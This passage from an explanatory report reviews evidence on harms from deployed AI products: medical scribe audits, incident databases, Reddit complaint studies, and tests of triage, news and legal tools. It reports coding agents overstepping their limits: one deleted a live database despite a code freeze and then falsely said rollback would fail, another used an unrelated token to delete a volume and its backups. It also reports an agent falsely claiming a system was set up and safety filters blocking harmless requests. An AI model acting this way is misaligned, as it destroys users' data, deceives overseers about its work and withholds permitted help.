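| Missing mental health details in at least one test | 17 | The note left out key details of a problem that the patient had described |
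| Missing mental health details in both tests | 6 | The same kind of omission in each of the two notes |

These numbers count systems that made an error at least once, so they are not error rates per note. A system that named one wrong drug counts the same as one that gets drugs wrong every day. Summaries of the audit can also mislead. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that 30% of the systems had incomplete documentation or omissions. However, that figure includes only the systems that left out mental health details in both tests, and 85% left them out in at least one.

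The products could do better or worse in clinics than in the tests. The suppliers produced their notes offline, with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. But the tests took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and suppliers may have improved their software since. Two recordings are too few to represent the range of accents, illnesses and interruptions in real consultations.

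The errors hardly affected the purchase. Accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. Bidders needed 371 points, with no minimum for accuracy, so a supplier with perfect marks elsewhere could have scored zero for accuracy and still finished with 510. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

That left the doctors to catch the errors. OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors with digital tools, issued guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor wants suppliers to add a confirmation step. This would at least show who accepted a note, though a doctor in a hurry could confirm it without reading it.

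Doctors' own notes also contain mistakes and gaps, and a tired doctor writing up a consultation in the evening may forget what a scribe would have recorded. The audit shows that Ontario approved software with serious errors. But it doesn't compare the software's notes with notes that doctors wrote from the same recordings, so it doesn't show whether patients' files have become less accurate as a result.

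### How the affected person finds out

Jake Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had said with a screenshot. A Maccabi supporter who could not get a ticket had no comparable evidence. The police report went to the safety advisory group, and the public learned of its contents through a leak to the media. *The Sunday Times* then asked the Dutch police, who did not recognise some of the claims. Most people with a false statement in their file cannot count on a newspaper to investigate it.

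A suspect has a better chance of challenging an error in the report if the defence lawyer also gets the footage. The recording can show that a witness never mentioned a threat. But someone has to watch it, and a suspect may plead guilty before anyone does.

Patients who can read their notes may notice a listed medicine that they don't take, but other errors are harder to spot. "No masses found" looks like an ordinary examination result, and a patient may not know whether the doctor checked for masses. To notice an omission, a patient would have to remember telling the doctor something that isn't in the notes. If the clinic has deleted the recording, it can't be used to check the patient's account against the notes.

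Records also spread errors. A wrong drug in a medical file can reach every doctor who later consults it, and correcting the error in one place may not correct copies in letters and referrals. This makes it harder to fix than a doubtful answer about a refund, which a customer can clear up with one call to the shop.

### Output that software carries out

Even accurate text can do harm if software sends it to the wrong people. In September 2024, an AI transcription tool recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where staff discussed patients, and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The Auditor General of Ontario reports that the hospital had not approved the tool and that a former staff member had used it. The patients were not in the meeting and could not stop the message. If someone had been required to approve the list of recipients, they might have noticed the former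 employees on it. Restoring files from a backup cannot undo a disclosure like this.

Deleted data is sometimes recoverable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was to change nothing without permission. It still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When he asked about restoring the data, the agent said a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

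The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so the agent still had permission to alter the live database, and the software did not ask Lemkin to confirm the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X. He announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The backup existed, but Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed the agent's false answer about it.

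An accident in April 2026 did more damage to people outside the company involved. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had run into a problem with login credentials in a test environment. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions, and Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

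The volume contained the live database. Railway stored its backups in the same volume, so the request deleted those as well, and the most recent other copy that Crane could find was three months old. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have kept the interruption short. Railway later recovered the data. In the meantime, people arrived to collect cars at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

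## Incident databases and users' own reports

A single case cannot show whether a kind of harm is common, so researchers also study large collections of reports. Some collections consist mainly of news stories, and others of complaints that users post online. The most common harms differ between the two types of collection, mostly because journalists and users report different kinds of harm.

### How an event becomes an incident

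Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it before it becomes a numbered incident. The database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves AI, so an entry may describe an unproven claim or an event that hurt nobody. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses software to find and label news stories for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm later.

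According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Both are worldwide, so the gap comes from how they collect and define incidents. By November 2026 the OECD's total was about 18,935. On one day that month, its software labelled 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. Anyone looking for wrong answers in software products would have to remove many entries like these. Combining the databases doesn't solve the problem, because most of the entries come from the automated OECD monitor. It supplied 7,027 of the 9,705 in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents.

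Human editors also affect what a database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Many are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

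### What 499 incidents contain

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) went through the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, by hand. They kept 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. For each, two researchers recorded up to two groups of people harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every contributing failure.

Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents (40%). Many of these involved deepfakes, which are fake images, videos or voices of real people. Hallucination contributed to 56 incidents (11%). In 23 incidents, some of which also involved hallucination, someone used AI for work that needs professional training or standards and didn't review the output properly. Hallucination was common among the 219 incidents involving systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common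 failure for every other type of output.

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, usually because someone else had used it maliciously or without disclosing it. Harm to users, who included companies as well as individuals, was most often tied to hallucination. Some hallucinations also affected other people, as when lawyers cited nonexistent cases in court. The researchers recorded two failures for these incidents: hallucination by the model and improper use by the person who had not checked its output. The invented football match in the West Midlands Police report would fit the same description.

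News reports often don't establish whether anyone came to harm. In such cases, Li and colleagues imagined the worst outcome and recorded that. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed it was and that the owner had suffered significant harm. By the same rule, New York's MyCity chatbot could count as having harmed workers whose employers took their tips, although nobody has identified such an employer. This approach is useful for finding dangers to prevent, but the 499 incidents include both actual and possible harms, so they can't be used as a count of injuries.

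### What Reddit users complain about

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for AI harms described in Reddit posts. They collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in the 1,000 communities with the highest proportions of posts about AI harms. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, picked out about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or a serious worry about one. It then built a list of 12 categories from the posts and assigned each post to every category that applied.

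| Category | Posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | 94,005 | Ignored instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | Anxiety about AI (40,959) |
| Technical failures | 80,345 | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform rules and lack of redress | 77,704 | Blocking of harmless content (24,513) |
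| Privacy | 73,815 | Exposure of personal data (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | Algorithms that manage gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | Job losses (24,336) |
| Agents and devices | 50,670 | Faulty smart devices and robots (23,241) |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | Prompt injection and jailbreaks (3,493) |
| Copyright and creative work | 9,157 | Imitation of artists' styles (5,847) |

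The category names can mislead. Invented facts, the narrow sense of hallucination, account for 28,238 posts, about 5% of the total. The rest of the hallucination category is mostly ignored instructions, faulty code and wrong calculations. Half of the psychological category is anxiety about AI in general, which may not come from a chatbot's bad answer. Much of the bias category concerns the software that sets delivery drivers' pay. However, the 24,513 posts about blocked content include complaints about safety filters that rejected harmless requests, a problem that rarely makes the news.

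The filter that picked out the posts also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Only 35 of the 50 kept posts were about AI harms, a precision of 0.70. If that rate holds for the whole collection, more than 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are irrelevant. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove irrelevant posts, but only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other", so many of the irrelevant ones are probably still counted under some harm. Multiplying each category's count by 0.70 would not fix this, because the mistakes may be concentrated in vague categories such as frustration.

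Recall is the share of genuine harm posts that the filter keeps. The reported value of 0.97 corresponds to a sample with 35 genuine posts among those the filter kept and one among the 50 it rejected. But the sample had equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, whereas in the full collection the filter rejected nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of those rejected posts was also genuine, the filter missed about 100,000 posts, and its recall was nearer 0.8. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single post, and the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed posts runs from about 3,000 to 550,000.

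The number of posts rose over the 18 months, so the researchers looked for complaints that grew faster than the total. Posts about AI agents increased steeply in early 2026, as tools such as OpenClaw began to act on users' computers. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another had repeatedly been told that a system was "fully set up" when part of it did not exist. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew more steadily, and many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use it.

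Grief over altered or discontinued AI companions came in bursts. The largest were in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o. Several plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for dangerous advice, so withdrawing it may have protected some users while distressing others.

### How complaints differ between chatbots

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit complaints about seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers collected 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments from 51 communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. They used a language model to extract the problems users described and sort them into seven categories based on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. When the researchers sorted 200 examples themselves, the model's categories matched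 theirs 87% of the time.

About 58% of the problems concerned validity and reliability, which covers false statements, inconsistent answers and misunderstood requests. Accountability and transparency came next with 16%, followed by security and resilience with 9% and safety with 6%. Fairness, privacy and explainability made up the remaining 10%.

The researchers then calculated how many complaints of each kind each chatbot would have if all seven had the same mix of complaints, and compared these numbers with the actual ones. ChatGPT had more complaints about safety and fairness than expected, and Gemini had more about privacy. Claude had more about security and resilience, largely because of unstable service. Complaints about Qwen, an open model from China, were concentrated on reliability.

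These differences don't show which chatbot is safest. Suppose one chatbot has 100 complaints, ten of them about safety, and another has 20 complaints, four of them about safety. The second has twice the share of safety complaints but fewer than half as many. The sample consists of top-ranked posts and their comments, so one popular thread can contribute many complaints about the same event. The statistical test treats these complaints as independent, which probably makes some differences look more certain than they are. The data also end before GPT-5 came out, so they describe older products.

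### Why the rankings differ

Most incidents in the news-based data of Li, Bickersteth and colleagues harmed someone who had not used the system. More than 70% of posts in the Reddit data of Rowe and colleagues described harm to the person writing. A journalist is likely to cover a deepfake of a politician but not a chatbot that ignored the same instruction three times, though the chatbot's user may well complain on Reddit. A patient may not know that their file contains an invented test result, and so may not report it.

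Both kinds of source also cover some groups more than others. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A mistake that would be reported in many countries if ChatGPT made it may get no news coverage if a small firm's booking assistant makes it.

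Slow harms are hard to find in the news because there is no single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and concludes that its method probably undercounts gradual harms such as emotional dependence. Every account in that collection came from a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child. Slow harms are easier to find on forums, and the Reddit data include 19,100 posts about addiction to AI, dependency or over-reliance.

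Neither source can record a harm that nobody noticed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues recorded a lost opportunity only once in 499 incidents, but AI may deprive people of opportunities more often than that, since those who lose one may never find out, like a tenant whom a chatbot has misled about housing vouchers. Forum users, on the other hand, sometimes blame AI without proof. One applicant in the Reddit data was rejected within five minutes of a recorded interview and concluded that an AI must have analysed their expressions and intonation. The applicant may be right, but the speed of the reply doesn't prove it.

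### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

R = N × h × q

R is the number of reports, N is the number of uses, h is the share of uses that cause harm, and q is the share of those harms that someone notices and reports. The formula assumes that every report is genuine and that nobody reports the same harm twice.

The databases supply at best R, the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product has 50 reports and 10 million uses. If people report half of all harms, there were 100 harms, or one in 100,000 uses. If they report 1%, there were 5,000, or one in 2,000 uses. So even a company that knows how often customers use its product cannot calculate the rate of harm without knowing what share of harms people report. Someone who also lacks N, the number of uses, cannot tell whether the 50 reports come from a dangerous product with few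 users or a fairly safe one with millions.

Trends in reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how use and reporting habits have changed. If reports double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, but only if people are as likely to report harm as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting is the larger effect. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure harm per use. More news about product launches could lower it even if no product became safer.

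Companies are in a better position to measure harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on incidents in their own systems, but that outsiders cannot analyse these data if the companies keep them internal. Deployers could also check a random sample of conversations for errors, without relying on complaints.

### General chatbots and products built on them

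None of these collections shows what share of harms comes from integrated products, such as a shop's support chat, and what share from general chatbots. The comparison by Li, Ma and colleagues is about general chatbots. Rowe and colleagues sort posts by type of harm, so only a few subcategories suggest which kind of product was involved. In one, 22,796 posts, about 4% of the total, come from people who could not get past automated support to reach a human or appeal a decision. In another, 10,427 posts concern errors when AI systems call tools. Some of these posts are probably about integrated products, but the same post can appear in both groups, and general chatbots also call tools.

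In Atherton's roundup, 11 incidents are grouped under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks, and at least eight of their titles name ChatGPT or GPT-4o. The group on errors in legal, journalistic and other formal documents has 19 incidents. Among the first 15 by incident number, three titles name a specialised product, such as the legal research tool Westlaw CoCounsel, three name a general assistant or a developer's own tool, and nine name no product. Readers therefore often can't tell from the title whether a lawyer's invented citation came from ChatGPT or from expensive legal software.

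App-store reviews at least identify the app. *My AI is Lying to Me* uses them to study hallucinations that users report, but its examples of AI apps include ChatGPT and Copilot, so the reviews are not necessarily of integrated products. To tell which reports concern integrated products, researchers would need to record who built the product, who deployed it and whose model it used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does not record the provider or the deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* links incidents to both, but its main analysis leaves out the company that supplied an underlying model.

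## Tests of products already on the market

Testers can calculate an error rate by asking a product a fixed set of questions, because they can count and read all the answers. News stories and complaints don't provide such a rate. The rate applies only to the questions in the test.

### How outsiders test a finished product

Testers write the questions and decide on the right answers, ideally before they see the product's replies. They enter each question as a customer would, usually in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Experts then grade the replies. Many testers also use a severity scale, since a small omission should not count as much as a dangerous instruction. For example, *Large language models for late-life depression* graded how well three assistants judged the urgency of older patients' symptoms. ChatGPT rated the urgency too low in nine of 90 responses,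 but severely too low in only two.

A test of a product already on the market measures the model, system prompt, retrieval and interface together, as customers use them, so the result describes what customers would get. But a poor score doesn't show which part is at fault, and an update to any part can make the score out of date without outsiders noticing.

### ChatGPT Health

Scott Winters has asked a court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced on January 7, 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service's triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. A team led from Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, collected 960 responses through the ordinary website between January 9 and 11. According to the team's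 log, the product was running on GPT-5 mini with reasoning switched on.

The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors independently chose the right level of urgency for each of these 60 vignettes and agreed closely. The team then sent every vignette in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether it mentioned an obstacle such as a lack of insurance.

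For half of the vignettes, the doctors accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Urgency too low | Urgency too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

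The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses. Each of the 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses cover only two scenarios: an asthma attack that an inhaler only partly relieves, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the errors. In one reply, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

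The remaining five errors involved ketoacidosis. The supplementary tables to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* show that all five occurred when the message included laboratory results. When the message gave only symptoms, the product recommended the emergency department all 16 times. Extra information did not always help, although it improved accuracy across the whole test.

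On January 27, the team added four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six emergencies, it made 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% for the first two emergencies estimates the share of real emergencies that the product would miss, because both depend on which emergencies the testers chose. A referee cautioned in the paper's published *Peer Review File* that if the variants barely change the answers, the 960 responses are not 960 separate tests.

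The product sent most people with harmless complaints to a doctor, though never to an emergency department. This wastes appointments and money, but it is much less dangerous than missing an emergency.

### Remarks, crisis messages and patient groups

In vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice differed from the product's baseline answer in 13% of responses with a remark by a friend or relative and 3% of those without. According to the paper's abstract, this was because people played down the symptoms, but the methods section describes some of the remarks as false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changes after a remark stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. In vignettes with one right answer, remarks made no significant difference.

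The results for crisis messages are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner linking to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The team tested seven scenarios in which a patient had suicidal thoughts, again with and without medical findings. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and never when the message also included normal test results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer. A test of the underlying model alone would have missed this failure, because the banner is separate from the model's reply.

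Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that the banner was less reliable for patients at higher risk, but the evidence for this is thinner. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had mentioned a method, and in 23 of 96 to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method in mind. All 23 came from a single scenario. The press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), refers to users who described "specific plans", but the researchers told the referees that these scenarios included "fleeting thoughts" of a method. The banner's inconsistency is a serious fault even if higher risk did not make it less likely to appear.

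The test found no significant effect of race or sex. Among patients who needed care within 48 hours, the product rated the urgency too low for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The figures for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%. However, the racial difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them, so the test could have missed a substantial bias. Bias audits need many more cases in which an error is possible.

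### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Unlike ordinary messages to a chatbot, the prompts in this test told the product to use only the information in the message, to choose one of four letters, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. One referee suggested letting the product answer freely and having doctors grade the replies. The authors replied that a fixed format made the answers comparable and avoided subjective grading, but they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also expected the results to be no better with real users' incomplete messages. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

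Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they sent their questions directly to general-purpose models. Their first experiment, published in March 2026, used 17 new scenarios and five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right urgency in 63.6% of responses under the exam format and 70.1% when they received patient-style messages and could answer freely.

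The effect was much larger in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The count rose from six to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from zero to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The researchers had written their own cases with the help of language models, so this asthma case differed from the one ChatGPT Health had failed. Their ketoacidosis patient was far more obviously ill than the original one, with vomiting and three days without insulin. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the original symptom-only prompts, using all 16 variants for each emergency. GPT-5.2 now chose emergency care every time, even when it had to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the new asthma case, chose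 emergency care in only seven of 16 attempts on the original asthma prompts and nine of 16 on ketoacidosis. Removing parts of the exam format did not consistently help.

Given the same 16 asthma prompts as GPT-5.2 and the same requirement to answer with a letter, ChatGPT Health had chosen emergency care once. The answer format therefore can't fully explain its errors. Its weaker model, its settings or its instructions may have contributed, but an outside test can't separate their effects.

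### The second experiment

In an October 2026 revision, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an experiment with all 60 original vignettes. They used only the baseline variant of each, in which the patient is a white man and there is no remark or obstacle to care. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, and rewrote the vignettes in a patient's voice without changing the facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

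| Message and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Urgency too low, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's voice, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free answers were slightly less accurate than answers in the exam format. When the team kept the original wording and removed only the instructions about how to answer, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers therefore softened their claim. In the title of their first version, they had blamed the format and "not model capability", but they changed this to "not only" in the new title.

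All of the apparent errors behind the 50% in the middle row were recommendations to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the ER now", so the two language models that graded the free answers put "today" in the less urgent category. Of all the free answers, 60% depended on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the free answers considered 20 safe, but the sample was small and deliberately weighted towards difficult cases.

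In a real conversation, the patient would report the reading and the chatbot could change its advice. Neither the original test nor the two experiments allowed this. The researchers suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before anyone grades its advice. Measuring what people do with the advice would still require trials with human users.

The revision also reports that ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in the baseline variant of only one of the four emergency vignettes, a rate of 25% instead of 52%. The lower figure makes the product look better than it is, because ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 15 of the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette, and the baseline was the one it got right.

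The original finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly underestimated the severity of one kind of asthma attack on prompts that a stronger OpenAI model handled correctly. The 52% figure does not show that ChatGPT Health would tell half of the people who consult it in an emergency to stay home.

### Comparisons and later versions

No nurses or doctors answered the triage test's prompts under the same restrictions, so the test lacks a direct human baseline. Doctors may also disagree on the right answers. In the second experiment, the reviewing doctor looked again at 15 disputed responses and chose an urgency within the original study's accepted range for only six.

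ChatGPT Health can be roughly compared with older triage tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found that such tools rated the urgency too low in 2% to 17.2% of assessments across patients at all levels of urgency. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT Health is 9%, or 43 of the 480 responses with a single right answer. This is a fairer comparison than one using the 52%, but the studies used different patients and definitions, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is as safe as the other tools.

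Chatbots also did better on psychiatric emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), they rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. A fund run by the UK AI Security Institute paid for the study, and Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings.

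ChatGPT Health has changed since January. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to American users on July 23. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model on the free plan, had made "meaningful gains" in recognising when someone may need urgent care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses to help the company measure and improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. These efforts may well have fixed the asthma error, but confirming that would require repeating the same prompts on the current product. Mount Sinai said in February that the team planned to test updated versions.

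### News assistants

Urgency can be rated on at least a rough scale, but news answers are harder to rate because they can contain only true statements and still mislead. For example, an answer may present a politician's opinion as fact or cite an article that doesn't support the claim.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the assistants in May and June 2025 and graded about 3,000 answers. They gave separate grades for several qualities, including accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

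Significant problems appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had at least a minor problem. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, ahead of accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of missing or misleading sources. Some accuracy errors came from outdated information, as when assistants still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025.

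The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, with 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors. The second test covered more languages, broadcasters and questions, so the drop from 51% to 45% does not measure progress.

As in the triage test, the prompts differed from everyday use. They asked the assistants to rely on the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible. This made it easier for journalists to check answers against their own articles, but it may have caused sourcing errors that an unrestricted search would have avoided. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, although an invented quotation is an error regardless of who grades it.

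The 45% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary search results, or a hurried reading of a news site, would misinform people about the same questions, which someone deciding whether to use an assistant would also want to know. The figure also describes products from mid-2025, and all four companies have since replaced their models.

### Legal research tools

Companies sell legal research tools on the promise that retrieving real cases from a database will prevent invented citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this promise in *Hallucination-Free?* with more than 200 questions about American law. They ran the tests in spring 2024, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

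The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claim. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists would not notice that it fails to support the claim.

| Product, spring 2024 | Hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

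Retrieval reduced the errors but did not come close to eliminating them. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had equal hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions correctly, while Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60%. As with general models, a low hallucination rate may partly reflect unanswered questions, so a buyer needs to know both the hallucination rate and how often the product fails to answer fully.

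Some questions contained a false assumption. One was why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake. A general database search would at least have returned the decision, where a lawyer could see who dissented.

The choice of product caused a dispute here too. The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, because the researchers could not get access to it. Thomson Reuters, which owns both, objected that Practical Law was the wrong product for many of the questions. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

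In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a report on legal research that included the human baseline the Stanford study lacked. It compared three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The overall scores combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

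ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised tools, which did better mainly on citing suitable authorities. That difference may justify their price for a lawyer who has to defend each citation in court. The comparison did not include the Lexis and Westlaw products from the Stanford study, so it can't show whether those have improved. A higher average score also doesn't make an AI answer safe to file unchecked, because the products and the lawyers may make different mistakes.

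## Paired tests for bias

The test of ChatGPT Health varied patients' race and sex, but had too few cases to rule out a substantial bias. Researchers who audit models for bias use the same method, called a paired test, on a larger scale. They change one detail of an input, such as a name, and compare the outputs. Most of these audits are about hiring.

### How a paired test works

Economists used paired tests long before language models existed. They sent employers fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, then counted the replies to each. To test a model, researchers give it the same kind of applications and ask which applicants it would shortlist.

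Suppose a model assesses 1,000 pairs of applicants. In each pair, A has a name common among white Americans and B has one common among Black Americans. The model gives both applicants the same answer in 910 pairs, shortlists only A in 60, and shortlists only B in 30. A's shortlisting rate is therefore 3 percentage points higher than B's.

McNemar's test shows whether a gap like this could easily be chance. It ignores the 910 pairs with matching answers, because they don't contribute to the gap. If the name favoured neither group, the other 90 should split roughly 45 to 45. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

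(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 10 or more in about 1 in 600. The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5 points. A split of 260 to 230 would also give a gap of 3 points, but its statistic would be only 1.8, which chance could easily produce.

Names may have affected decisions even if the gap is zero. If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, neither group would have had an advantage, but 90 applicants would still have missed a place that an applicant identical except for the name got. Some of these differences may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Testers can estimate how many by sending some applications twice unchanged.

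### The four-fifths rule

Real job applicants don't come in matched pairs, but an employer can compare the share of each group it selects. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, the first rate is only 75% of the second, which is a warning sign of adverse impact. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that a procedure can pass the rule and still have an unlawful adverse impact.

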